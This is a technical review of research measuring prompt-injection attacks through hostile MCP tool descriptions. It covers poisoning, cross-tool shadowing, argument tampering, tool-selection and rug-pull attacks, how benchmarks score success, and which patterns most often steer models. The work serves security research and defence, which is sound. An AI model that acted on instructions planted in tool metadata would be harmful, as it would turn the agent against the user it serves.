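# Measuring attacks through hostile tool descriptions in LLM agents, and the defences against them

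## How tool descriptions reach a model and how attacks on them are scored

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model carries out a user's task by calling tools, which are functions that look up the weather, send an email, edit a file or query a database. The model has no access to the code behind a tool, so it chooses which tool to call, and with what arguments, by reading the tool description, a short text written by the tool's provider. A malicious provider can use this text to steer the agent against its user.

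Researchers began measuring such attacks in 2025, and their results vary widely. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao et al., 2025) found that OpenAI's o1-mini followed hostile descriptions in 72.8% of trials. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reported attack success rates of 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro and 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Differences between models explain part of the gap, but the two studies also used different attacks and defined success differently. The figures therefore mean little unless the reader knows how a description reaches the model and what each study counted as a success.

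### One request from start to finish

Most of these studies concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools on outside servers. The MCP *Specification* (2025) distinguishes three parties. The host is the application the person uses, such as a chat program or a code editor. The client is a connector inside the host. The server is the program that offers tools, and anyone can publish one.

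Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the version in force since 28 July 2026, illustrates the cycle with a weather tool. The client first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns an entry for each tool, containing a name (`get_weather`), a one-line description and an input schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts. The weather tool accepts one argument, `location`, which has its own short description in the schema (a city name or zip code). The name, description and schema together make up the tool's metadata.

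The host then copies the entries into the model's context, which is all the text from which the model produces its next output. The protocol does not limit the content or length of a description. Shaikh and Montaruli traced the path of a description through the code of eleven agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents. All eleven passed the description to the model word for word, without checking its content.

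Now the user asks about the weather in New York. The model reads the question alongside the entries for every connected tool, picks `get_weather` and writes "New York" as the location. This is only a proposed call, written as structured text. If the host goes ahead, the client sends a `tools/call` request, and the server runs the tool and returns a line of text giving the weather as 72°F and partly cloudy. The host adds that line to the context, and the model either answers the user or proposes another call.

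The 2025 Model Context Protocol specification advises hosts to let a person refuse a tool call and to show that person the arguments before the call is sent, but it says the protocol itself cannot enforce this. Even a host that follows the advice requests approval only after the model has read every description and chosen a call, and the user may not have seen the text that prompted that choice.

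The July 2026 version of the protocol removed the opening handshake and the ongoing session between client and server, so each request is now independent (Model Context Protocol, 2026). That earlier design is why many papers say descriptions enter the context at "registration". Tool lists now also include how long a client may store and reuse them (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). Shaikh and Montaruli ran their trials on 22–24 July, days before the release. Descriptions still take the same route from the server to the model's context, so the older results are still relevant to current agents.

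### Poisoned descriptions and poisoned outputs

A tool's description can do harm before anyone calls the tool, because the model has already read it. Suppose a user has connected a weather server and a clock server. When the user asks about the weather, the model has read the clock tool's description too. If that description contains an instruction about weather lookups, the model may follow it, even though the clock tool never runs. In all of Wang and colleagues' tests, a legitimate tool performs the unwanted action and the poisoned tool is never called. Sandboxing the hostile tool's code would not help, since the code plays no part in the attack.

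An instruction hidden in a tool's output reaches the model only after the agent calls that tool. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks a health application for reviews of a dentist, where one of the reviews is an instruction to book an appointment. The review tool itself is not malicious, and the attacker only needs to be able to post a review. Using a hostile description is harder because the attacker must get the user to install a server, but the description can then stay in the context for every request, whatever the user asks about. Researchers class both attacks as indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives through something other than the user's message, and *MCP-ITP* (2026) treats tool poisoning as a specialised form of it.

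The same attack text does not work equally well in tool outputs and tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues took attacker instructions that Zhan and colleagues had written for tool outputs in *InjecAgent*, moved them into tool descriptions, and tested them on Qwen3-8b, a small open model from Alibaba. With the model's reasoning mode on, the moved instructions succeeded in 0.1% of trials, against 41.8% for attacks written as descriptions from the start. With reasoning off, the figures were 0.0% and 14.0%. Wang and colleagues argue that a model treats an output as something to deal with now because it is the newest item in the context, whereas a bare command in a description sits among many static entries and has no link to the task. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and they tested only one model in two modes. The comparison does show that success rates for attacks written for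 outputs are a poor guide to how well attacks in descriptions work, but it doesn't show which channel is more dangerous.

The same caution applies to defences. Several papers report defence results on *AgentDojo* (2024), a simulated environment in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while an attacker interferes. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) points out that AgentDojo contains no malicious tools, and that the attacker instead inserts text into the outputs of honest tools. A low attack rate on AgentDojo is therefore evidence that a defence works against hostile outputs, but the benchmark doesn't test it against hostile tool descriptions.

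### The attacks, with harmless examples

*Tool poisoning* is the broad term for placing text in tool metadata that steers an agent towards actions its user did not ask for. A harmless example would be a dictionary tool whose description also gets the agent to create an empty file on the desktop every time it looks up a word. The security company Invariant Labs brought the problem to public attention in April 2025.

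Attackers can also put hostile text outside the description field. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, note that the argument descriptions in the input schema are also free text that the model reads. A tool's name alone can also lead a model to call a malicious tool. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026), a study of tools that web pages offer to agents, included a condition with a plausible business-like name and no hostile description. In that condition, models called the malicious tool in 39% of trials on average, ranging from 12% to 55% across the three models.

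In *cross-tool poisoning*, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another tool. For example, a joke-telling tool's description might lead the agent to check the weather before it opens any document. *MCPXKIT* (2025) lists this as a separate class of attack and stresses that it works even if the user never calls the tool with the hostile description.

*Argument tampering* causes the agent to call a tool with a value the attacker chose. For example, the user asks for the weather in Paris and the agent calls the right tool, but it enters "Lyon" as the location because the description of a clock tool contained a rule about locations. In a serious case, the altered value would be the recipient of an email or a payment. Someone who approves calls by glancing at the tool's name would approve the altered call, because the user did want that tool.

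In a *tool-selection attack*, a provider describes its tool so that an agent chooses it over competing tools. For example, two servers may offer equivalent weather tools, and the agent prefers the one whose provider describes it as more accurate. The result may be harmless, with the user getting a forecast from a different supplier. But *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes a harmful case in which the agent's work goes through a provider who may steal data or run malicious code. That paper discusses this attack under the heading "tool poisoning". Because papers use these terms differently, a reader comparing success rates has to check which attack each rate measures.

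Lastly, a provider can *change a description after approval*, which the security literature calls a rug pull. For example, a user approves a wallpaper tool, but a week later the server returns a new description under the old name, and the agent starts changing the screen saver as well. *ETDI* (2025) defines the attack more broadly, to include a provider who changes what the tool does without changing its description. According to *ETDI*, clients usually miss both kinds of change because they don't fetch and verify the full definition again before each call, and they don't ask for approval again if the name and version number are the same.

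*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, reports the same gap. It describes a demonstration against a WhatsApp tool in which a malicious server presented a benign description at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. The current version of MCP lets the tool list change over time but forbids servers to vary it as a side effect of other requests, a rule that a malicious server can ignore. The server itself sends notices of a changed list, and only to clients that have asked for them, so a client has to compare the old and new descriptions itself to catch a swap.

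### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the attack success rate:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ trials counted

The numerator and denominator of an attack's success rate both depend on a choice about what to count. In an invented experiment with 100 trials, the user asks for the weather in Paris, and a poisoned description of a clock tool is written to make the model change the city to Lyon.

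| What happened | Trials |
|---|---|
| The agent proposed a call with "Lyon", and the call ran | 18 |
| The agent proposed a call with "Lyon", but the call did not run | 12 |
| The agent looked up Paris as asked | 40 |
| The agent refused and warned about the clock's description | 10 |
| The agent produced output that the test program could not read | 20 |

If a proposed call counts as a success, there were 30 successes, and the ASR is 30% over all trials. Excluding the 20 unreadable outputs raises it to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. If the call has to run, the ASR is 18% over all trials and 22.5% over the valid ones. The highest figure is more than double the lowest, although all four come from the same trials.

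Published studies differ in these choices. Wang and colleagues count proposed calls and drop invalid outputs, the combination that gives 37.5% in the table. Zhan and colleagues report ASR both over valid outputs and over all outputs. The two figures differ widely for Llama2-70B, an older open model from Meta that produced a valid output in only 45.1% of trials. Its ASR was 86.9% over valid outputs and 39.2% over all outputs. For GPT-4, which produced almost no invalid outputs, the figures were 23.6% and 23.3%.

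There is a decent argument for excluding invalid outputs, because a model that fails to produce a readable call has shown incompetence rather than resistance, but an attack can itself cause that failure. In the *InjecAgent* data, Claude-2 gave valid outputs 98.0% of the time with no attack present and 59.8% of the time under the basic attack, so excluding invalid outputs discards many trials that the attack disturbed. Reporting the attack success rate both with and without invalid outputs, as Zhan and colleagues do, avoids this problem and requires no extra trials.

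Researchers must also decide how to count crashes and blocked requests. Shaikh and Montaruli leave errors out and divide the number of vulnerable trials by the total of vulnerable and resistant trials, which gives an overall rate of 22.9%. The choice makes little difference to that figure, which would fall to 22.4% if every error counted as resistance and rise to 24.9% if every error counted as a success. For Claude Fable 5, however, counting errors as successes raises the rate from 0.4% to 13.5%, because the provider's content filter stopped some trials before the model produced anything and the researchers recorded those as errors. Few people would call a blocked request a successful attack, but a low rate can depend heavily on how errors are classified.

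The success check, the rule or program that decides whether a trial counts as a success, matters at least as much. Shaikh and Montaruli require that the agent send out the call, and they classify each success by what happened next. In 12.1% of their 2,113 successes, a planted secret reached their test server. In another 23.0%, the server received a request without the secret. The remaining 64.9% were calls that left no trace on the server. Counting only the trials in which the secret arrived would lower the overall ASR to about 2.8%, but that would be too strict, because most of the untraced calls went to dummy tools that make no network requests.

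In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in files, terminal output and similar content, and measured success in two ways on one benchmark. The mean success rate was 19.6% when a language model judged the transcripts and 15.4% when rule-based checks examined what the agent had left behind. The judging model was instructed to ignore cases in which the agent merely noticed or quoted the planted text, so the difference does not come from counting mentions as compromises. *Render Before Reading* (2026) instead uses a strict measure, which requires the agent to achieve the attacker's goal with the right arguments, and a relaxed measure, which also accepts attempts with wrong or missing arguments.

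Studies can score the same event in opposite ways. When an agent calls the poisoned tool directly, Wang and colleagues record a failed attack, because their attacker wants a legitimate tool to carry out the attack. Such cases made up 18.9% of their failed attacks. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* counts a call to the malicious tool as a success.

An attack can also fail without the agent resisting it. Zhan and colleagues used GPT-4 to draft their attacker instructions and found that about 30% of the drafts left out a detail that the tool required. An agent that received one would have had to stop and ask for the missing detail, and would have looked safe even though it hadn't resisted the attack. The researchers fixed the drafts by hand before testing.

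### Scoring detectors and usefulness

Some defences scan descriptions before the model reads them. Two rates describe such a detector:

Detection rate = hostile descriptions flagged ÷ hostile descriptions tested

False-positive rate = benign descriptions flagged ÷ benign descriptions tested

Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that searches for suspicious patterns. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, a detection rate of 44%, and 9 of 125 benign descriptions, a false-positive rate of 7.2%. The share of alarms that are correct depends on both rates and on prevalence, the share of descriptions in real use that are hostile. If 1% of the descriptions in a registry of 10,000 were hostile, a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 90 hostile descriptions and 495 benign ones, so about five alarms in six would be false.

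An agent that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, and for that reason studies of defences also measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes:

Benign utility = user tasks completed ÷ user tasks attempted, with no attack present

Utility under attack = user tasks completed ÷ trials with an attack present

Definitions of the second rate vary. *AgentDojo* counts a task as completed only if the agent also avoided the attacker's side effects. *Kairos* (2026), a paper on a defence of the same name, checks only whether the agent completed the user's task. An agent that pays the user's bill but also sends money to the attacker passes only under the second definition.

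*Kairos* also combines two of the rates into a single score, benign utility × (1 − ASR). The score is high when a defence blocks attacks without disrupting ordinary work, but it doesn't measure whether the agent still completes the user's task under attack. In one of the paper's comparisons, the rival defence Progent tied for the highest combined score but completed only 5.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 37.1% for Kairos. Readers who want to know whether an attacker can stop an agent from completing its tasks therefore need utility under attack as a separate number.

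### What each kind of study can establish

A benchmark such as *MCPTox* runs a fixed set of attacks against many models and records the tool calls they propose. This makes it good for comparing models, but a proposed call may never run. Execution experiments, such as Shaikh and Montaruli's, connect working tools and look for effects outside the model. They get closer to actual harm, but the researchers still build the setting and leave the secret where an agent could find it.

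Automated search includes fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of generated inputs, and programs like *MCP-ITP* that look for effective hostile descriptions. A search can prove that a weakness exists, but its success rate is for the most effective texts it found, which may be far more harmful to the user than what an ordinary attacker would write.

Detector tests run a scanner over a labelled collection of descriptions and measure its detection and false-positive rates on that collection. They do not involve an agent, so they cannot show whether a missed description would have fooled a model. Only field surveys, in which researchers collect descriptions from servers that people can actually install, measure how common hostile descriptions are. If a survey uses a scanner to identify the hostile ones, the scanner's mistakes affect the survey's results. Audits involve reading code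 or specifications, as Shaikh and Montaruli did when they followed descriptions through the frameworks. An audit can establish that a check is missing, but the other methods are needed to find out how often anyone exploits the gap.

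## Benchmarks that count the tool calls a model proposes

A benchmark that records only the calls a model proposes does not have to run any tools, so researchers can try hundreds of attacks on many models, as Wang and colleagues did with MCPTox. Several other benchmarks of MCP security do run the tools. They also mix hostile descriptions with other kinds of attack, so readers have to pick out the results that concern descriptions.

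### How MCPTox works

Wang and colleagues collected 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers in eight application areas. Each test case pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. To write the cases, they gave GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 a few examples of an attack pattern and one server's full tool list, and asked for a new attack that one of those tools could carry out. People then reviewed every case to check that the action was possible and that any argument the attack altered actually existed. These are template attacks, meaning that the descriptions follow a fixed pattern and nobody adjusted them to the model under test.

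There are three patterns. The right-hand column averages the rates that Wang and colleagues print for each model setting.

| Pattern | Cases | Mean ASR |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for what the poisoned tool appears to offer, such as the time, and the agent uses another tool for an unwanted action | 224 | 31.0% |
| The user asks for something else, such as a new file, and a rule in the poisoned description adds an unwanted action | 548 | 27.4% |
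| The user asks for something else, and the rule changes an argument of the tool that the user needs | 725 | 46.9% |

The text of the paper gives 36.7%, 26.7% and 46.7%, which roughly match the printed rates for the second and third patterns but not the first. The case counts add up to 1,497, but the version that Wang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in March 2026 gives 1,348 cases and their current preprint gives 1,312. The percentages remain usable, but readers can't reliably convert them back into numbers of successful attacks.

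In each trial, the researchers put the poisoned tool's entry into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. The entries for the server's real tools are there too. They then send the request and give the model's proposed call one of four labels:

- *Success*: the agent calls a legitimate tool to carry out the unwanted action.
- *Ignored*: the agent does what the user asked, as if the hostile text were not there.
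- *Direct execution*: the agent calls the poisoned tool itself.
- *Refused*: the agent declines.

Outputs that fit none of these because they are invalid drop out of the calculation:

ASR = successes ÷ (successes + ignored + direct executions + refusals)

This denominator probably matters most for the small models in the study, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, because they are more likely to write tool calls that can't be parsed.

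### What MCPTox found

Wang and colleagues tested 16 models. They ran four of these, all from the Qwen3 family, with reasoning on and off, for 20 settings in total. They report an average attack success rate (ASR) of 36.5%, though the individual rates printed in the paper average 37.0%. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate at 72.8%, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 70.9% and Microsoft's Phi-4 at 70.2%. Qwen3-14b with reasoning off had the lowest, at 5.1%.

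The 72.8% for o1-mini combines rates that vary widely between attack patterns. With the plainest wording, the model followed 43.6% of the attacks in the first pattern and 90.2% of those that tampered with an argument. The simple mean of its nine published rates, one for each pattern in each of three wordings, is 66.7%. The published 72.8% is close to the mean weighted by the number of cases in each pattern. Nearly half the cases are argument tampering, so the model's overall rate would have been lower with fewer of them.

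Argument tampering was the most successful pattern in 18 of the 20 settings under the plain wording. Wang and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that models miss it because the call matches the user's request except for one value.

The other two wordings put a stock phrase from older prompt injection attacks before the hostile instruction. The researchers report that the phrases raised the average ASR by 2.0 and 2.6 points, though the printed rates imply a gain of between six and seven points for the second. The effect on a single model could be much larger. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one phrase cut the success rate of argument tampering from 47.7% to 6.4%, a larger difference than the gap between most pairs of models in the study, while the other raised it to 53.7%. Perhaps Anthropic had trained the model on attacks containing the phrase that lowered the rate.

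Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but even it refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that existing safety training is ineffective against tool poisoning, because the unwanted action looks like normal use of a trusted tool. The refusal rates show only that the models almost never objected openly. Most failed attacks were classed as "ignored", and a model that ignores a hostile description protects its user about as well as one that refuses, except that the user gets no warning. Refusals were too rare to explain more than a sliver of the difference between 5.1% and 72.8%.

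### Benchmarks that run the tools

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, started with 304 working tools from Smithery, a platform where people publish MCP servers, and wrote 65 user tasks for them. They made 405 attack tools by applying fixed rules to benign ones, such as adding a sentence of praise to the description. They combined tools, tasks and six harmful goals into 2,000 cases. The agent works in a real workspace, which the researchers check afterwards to see whether, for example, a protected file has changed.

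*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has 245 cases, each containing one attack, adapted from an existing set of tasks on real servers. The cases cover finance, navigation, code repositories, web search and browser automation. The researchers wrote short templates, had the coding assistant Cursor fill them in, and kept the results that people judged plausible. An agent can take up to 20 steps, and two programs then examine the log, one for the user's goal and one for the attacker's.

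In *MCPSECBENCH*, Yang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Desktop, OpenAI's platform and Cursor. They ran each of 17 attacks 15 times, and a language model judged whether the response matched what the attacker wanted. Attempts that failed for technical reasons, such as a missing file, count as neither successes nor refusals but stay in the denominator. *MCPXKIT* covers 31 attack types and gives success rates for 27 of them, each based on ten runs. In its tests of tool descriptions, an attack succeeds if the agent uses the malicious tool or produces the result that the tool's author intended.

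*When the Manual Lies* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) focuses on tool descriptions, as Wang and colleagues do. It calls the attack "tool description poisoning" and stresses that the malicious instructions are in the metadata an agent uses to plan, not in the tool's code.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Who wrote the attacks | Cases | Models | Runs per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPTox, by Wang and colleagues | The model proposes a legitimate tool call that serves the attacker | GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 from three patterns, with human review | 1,312, 1,348 or 1,497 | 16, in 20 settings | Not stated |
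| MCP Security Bench, by Zhang and colleagues | The state of the workspace shows that the attacker's goal was met | Researchers, by fixed changes to honest tools | 2,000 | 10 | Not stated |
| MCP-SafetyBench, by Zong and colleagues | A program finds the attack's effect in the log | Researchers' templates, filled in by Cursor, with human review | 245 | 13 | 3 |
| MCPSECBENCH, by Yang and colleagues | A language model judges that the response matches the attacker's aim | Researchers | 17 attacks | 3 products | 15 |
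| *MCPXKIT* | The agent uses the malicious tool or produces the intended result | Researchers | 27 attack types with rates | Not named | 10 |

Zong and colleagues ran each of the 245 cases in MCP-SafetyBench three times. The overall rates they report all correspond to whole numbers of cases, so they apparently reduced the three runs to one verdict per case, which means the repeated runs do not triple the amount of data.

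### Instructions hidden in a description

The condition closest to MCPTox in Zhang and colleagues' study adds a plain command to the end of a legitimate tool's description. It succeeded in 20.2% of cases on average, but the rate varied widely among the ten models. It was 0% for Llama 3.3 70B, 1.0% for Qwen3 8B, 2.6% for GPT-4o-mini, 48.9% for GPT-5, 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 66.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.

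These figures help to explain why the *InjecAgent* instructions, which were also plain commands, almost never worked when Wang and colleagues moved them from tool outputs into descriptions. That test used only Qwen3-8b, which also hardly ever followed the plain commands in Zhang and colleagues' study, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 followed two in three. The choice of model may therefore explain the near-zero rate as much as the move from outputs to descriptions does.

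Which channel is more dangerous depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues also put commands into tool outputs, disguised as messages from the user. Averaged over the ten models, these fake user messages worked 45.7% of the time, more than twice as often as the plain command in a description. But GPT-5 followed only 0.3% of the fake user messages and 48.9% of the commands in descriptions, while GPT-4o-mini followed 91.8% and 2.6%. Someone who chose defences from the averages would protect the less dangerous channel for GPT-5.

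Zong and colleagues divide tool poisoning into six kinds. Descriptions that redirect the agent to a different tool under some pretext succeeded in 70.6% of cases. The other five kinds averaged 19.1%, ranging from 7.7% for descriptions that insert unsafe web addresses to 36.1% for descriptions that claim to need a second tool. The 70.6% figure appears to rest on only 11 cases, because every model's rate is a multiple of one eleventh. Success rates also varied widely between models. Shell commands hidden in descriptions succeeded 3.2% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4 and 83.9% of the time with o4-mini, while most of the other models stayed below 25%.

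### Tampering with arguments

MCP-SafetyBench has its own version of argument tampering. In one case, the user asks about holdings in Johnson & Johnson, and the poisoned description makes the agent look up Tesla instead. These attacks succeeded in an average of about 19% of cases across the 13 models, compared with 47% in MCPTox.

The two studies used different models and attacks, but task length may also matter. In MCPTox the model has to write one call. In MCP-SafetyBench an agent may need many steps to reach the call the attacker wants to alter, and these agents often failed along the way. With no attack present, GPT-5 completed 45.9% of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 22.6%. If an agent gives up before the poisoned step, the attack counts as failed.

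Zhang and colleagues tested a different attack using arguments, in which the input schema includes a field the tool doesn't need, such as the name of the model calling it. The attack succeeds if the agent fills in the field. It had the highest average success rate of all 12 attack types, 76.5%. It is hard to judge how serious this is, because models are supposed to fill in the fields in a schema and a model's name is not very sensitive. However, the same method could be used to request more sensitive information.

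Yang and colleagues ran a similar test, in which an argument collects a list of all the agent's tools. All three products supplied the list in all 15 runs, but the user's message told the agent to do so. Without that instruction, the products sometimes gave only the current tool's name, or none. The 100% success rate is therefore a poor measure of what the tool's metadata can achieve on its own.

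Descriptions can also change the arguments a model passes without giving any command that conflicts with the task. Zong and colleagues added alarming security warnings to the descriptions of harmless repository tools, then tested four models. All four still used the tools. GPT-5 and Grok 4 made new repositories private, while GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B kept the default settings. Making the repositories private was a sensible reaction to the warnings, but argument tampering exploits the same readiness to act on descriptions.

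### Influencing other tools and the choice of tool

Three of the benchmarks test cross-tool poisoning under the name "tool shadowing" or "shadowing". *MCPXKIT* gives success rates of 80% against a weather tool and 70% against a tool that fetches web pages. In MCP-SafetyBench, the average over 13 models was 33%. Yang and colleagues found rates of 20% for Claude Desktop, 53.3% for OpenAI's platform and 6.7% for Cursor. They found that Cursor restricts repeated or sequential tool calls within one turn, which stopped the attack before it could finish. Its low rate therefore reflects a limit on the product's abilities, and could rise if an update lifted that limit.

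Yang and colleagues also report a rate of 100% for "tool poisoning" in all three products, but they tested a tool-selection attack, using a description written to match the user's request very closely. The figure doesn't measure the effect of hidden instructions, so it isn't comparable with the 72.8% from MCPTox.

Tool-selection rates also need a baseline. If an agent has two tools that look the same, it will pick the attacker's about half the time even if the description has no effect. *MCPXKIT* reports a 50% success rate for an attack that relies on two tools having similar descriptions, which is no better than chance. Its attack that claims a tool is the "best" succeeded in 70%, 90%, 80% and 50% of runs against four honest tools, and the last rate is also no better than chance. Descriptions claiming that the honest tool is out of date did better, at 80% to 100%. A control run with neutral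 wording would show how much of each rate is due to the attacker's text.

Zong and colleagues found an average rate of about 48% for biased descriptions. Zhang and colleagues tested promotional descriptions only in combination with a second attack, and three combinations averaged between 30.4% and 42.5%. In those trials the agent had to choose the wrong tool and then be misled by what the tool did next, so the rates understate how often the description led the agent to choose the tool.

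Yang and colleagues found that attacks by servers that turn malicious after approval succeeded 93.3% of the time against Claude Desktop and Cursor and 73.3% of the time against OpenAI's platform. MCP-SafetyBench reported an average success rate of 44% for such attacks, apparently from seven cases. These tests cover changes to what a tool does as well as to its description, so they don't isolate the effect of changing the description.

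The small numbers of runs add further uncertainty. If an attack succeeds in 15 runs out of 15, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 78% to 100%. Ten out of ten gives 69% to 100%, and five out of ten gives 19% to 81%. These intervals cover only the randomness in a product's response to one attack, so they reveal little about how it would respond to other hostile descriptions. MCPTox is better for that, despite its problems with counting, because it tests many different descriptions.

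### Scores that combine several measures

Zhang and colleagues combine security and utility in a single score, which they call net resilient performance (NRP):

NRP = PUA × (1 − ASR)

PUA, performance under attack, is the share of user tasks that the agent completes while an attack is present. A task counts as complete if the log shows that the agent called the honest tools the task requires, so the agent can pass without giving the user a correct answer. GPT-5 had the best NRP. It completed 84.3% of tasks and had an average ASR of 37.2%, which gives an NRP of 0.843 × (1 − 0.372), or about 53%.

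The formula resembles the combined score in *Kairos*, but that score uses utility measured without an attack. Zhang and colleagues have a good reason to measure utility under attack instead, since some attacks offer the agent a malicious alternative to the right tool, and the agent never faces that choice when there is no attack.

GPT-5's 53.0% may not be the share of trials in which the user got the task done and the attacker failed. The two would be equal if those outcomes were independent, but there is no reason to expect that. Given only the two rates, the true share could be anywhere between 47.2% and 62.8%. The researchers could count it directly from their logs.

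Multiplying the two rates can also give similar scores to agents with very different levels of security. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have almost the same NRP, 27.4% and 27.0%. The Llama model had an ASR of 19.7% and completed 34.1% of tasks under attack, whereas the Qwen model had an ASR of 47.2% and completed 51.2%.

*MCPXKIT* combines the success rate with ratings of severity, lasting damage and difficulty into an "efficacy" score from 1 to 10. Cross-tool poisoning and rug pulls both succeeded in 80% of runs, but their efficacy scores are 7.79 and 1.67, so it is better to use the success rates than the score.

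### Why the headline rates cannot be averaged or ranked

Eight of the models appear in at least two of the three larger benchmarks.

| Model | MCPTox, all attacks | MCP Security Bench, all attacks | MCP Security Bench, plain command in a description | MCP-SafetyBench, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.8% | 58.6% | 2.6% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.1% | 19.7% | 4.9% | – |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.6% | 23.4% | 4.9% | – |
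| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% | – | – | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 30.3% | 52.5% | 45.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | 52.5% | 66.9% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5 | – | 37.2% | 48.9% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 60.9% | 18.4% | 40.8% |

(Two Qwen3 models also overlap, but MCPTox has two rates for each, one with reasoning and one without.)

How the models rank on safety depends on the benchmark. GPT-5 looks safer than Claude Sonnet 4 in MCP Security Bench but less safe in MCP-SafetyBench. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash have similar rates in MCPTox, but in MCP Security Bench Gemini's overall rate is about half of GPT-4o-mini's, while its rate for commands in descriptions is 20 times as high. When a model's overall rates in two benchmarks agree, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's do, it is probably a coincidence, because the benchmarks use attacks that have little in common.

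About a quarter of the cases in MCP-SafetyBench tamper with the host program or the user's message rather than using a hostile server. Attacks on the host succeeded 81.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues include hostile outputs in their overall rate and give each of the 12 attack types equal weight, however many cases it has. Wang and colleagues appear to weight by cases. They also count a proposed call as a success, while Zhang and colleagues require a change in the workspace. An average of these overall rates would mostly reflect how many attacks of each kind the researchers happened to write.

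Headline figures can mislead even within one paper. Zhang and colleagues cite nine models and a peak ASR of 75.83% in their introduction, but their results table has ten models and a highest average of 60.94%. Comparisons are safest when they are between models that faced the same attack in the same study, and when they take into account how success was checked and how many cases were tested.

### Which models the rates describe

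The five benchmarks with rates tested the following models. For those that first appeared as a preview, the date is that of the preview.

| Released | Models |
|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (May), Gemma 2 9B (June), GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 (July), o1-mini (September), DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 (December) |
| January to June 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (January), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (March), GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Qwen3 family (April), Claude Sonnet 4 (May) |
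| July to December 2025 | Grok 4, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 (July), GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 (August), Claude Opus 4.5 (November) |

Three entries have no date because the exact model is unknown. Wang and colleagues list one model only as "Mistral", Yang and colleagues left Cursor on its automatic setting, which chooses the model, and *MCPXKIT* does not name a model for its experiments.

The newest model on the list, Claude Opus 4.5, appears only in Yang and colleagues' study, where it ran inside Claude Desktop. Every model in MCPTox came out before May 2025, apart from the Mistral model, which is undated. Developers have since replaced these models, and Shaikh and Montaruli's rate of 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 suggests that some of the replacements behave very differently. The 2025 rates are good evidence that hostile descriptions could steer the leading models of that year, but they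 can't be used to estimate the risk to someone who connects an agent to an unknown server today.

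## Experiments that run the tool calls and check for harm

A proposed tool call does no harm until software carries it out. Shaikh and Montaruli let the calls run, planted a secret where a misled agent could find it, and set up a web server to log whatever the server received. Zhang and colleagues also ran the tools in MCP Security Bench, but Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the same attacks in twelve software set-ups, so their results also show whether the software around a model protects against the attacks.

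### How a trial works

In each trial, an agent connects to two MCP servers. The legitimate server offers five working tools, three for handling files and two for exchanging data with websites. The malicious server offers the poisoned tools. The agent can also open a folder where the researchers have planted files containing a unique marker that stands in for a password. The researchers then give the agent a harmless request and record every tool call it makes.

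The study has 45 attack scenarios. The researchers ran each one with 18 models in eleven agent frameworks and in a twelfth set-up using OpenAI's programming interface with no framework, for a total of 12 × 18 × 45 = 9,720 trials. Of these, 268 did not run, mostly because four frameworks do not support the interface that GPT-5.5 requires, and another 237 ended in errors. The success rates are calculated from the remaining 9,215.

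Two programs check whether the attack succeeded. The first searches the agent's tool calls for the logging server's address, the secret marker or an attempt to read a planted file. It searches the malicious server's records as well as the transcript, because several frameworks scramble tool names in their transcripts and the researchers would otherwise have missed some leaks. The second searches the logging server's records for requests that arrived during the trial. A trial counts as a success if either program finds a match.

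### From 2,113 successes to 255 confirmed leaks

| What the records show | Trials | Share of scored trials |
|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the logging server | 255 | 2.8% |
| A request without the secret reached the logging server | 487 | 5.3% |
| The agent sent the logging server's address to one of the attacker's dummy tools | 1,067 | 11.6% |
| The agent read a planted file | 290 | 3.1% |
| The agent used a tool that the scenario did not allow | 14 | 0.2% |
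| All successes | 2,113 | 22.9% |

In the 742 trials (8.1%) in the top two rows, the network log confirms that the agent contacted the attacker's address. Almost none of the other successful trials could have produced a log entry, because only the two web tools on the legitimate server could reach the logging server. So neither 8.1% nor 2.8% can be taken as the true success rate, and the lack of a log entry doesn't make the other successes near misses.

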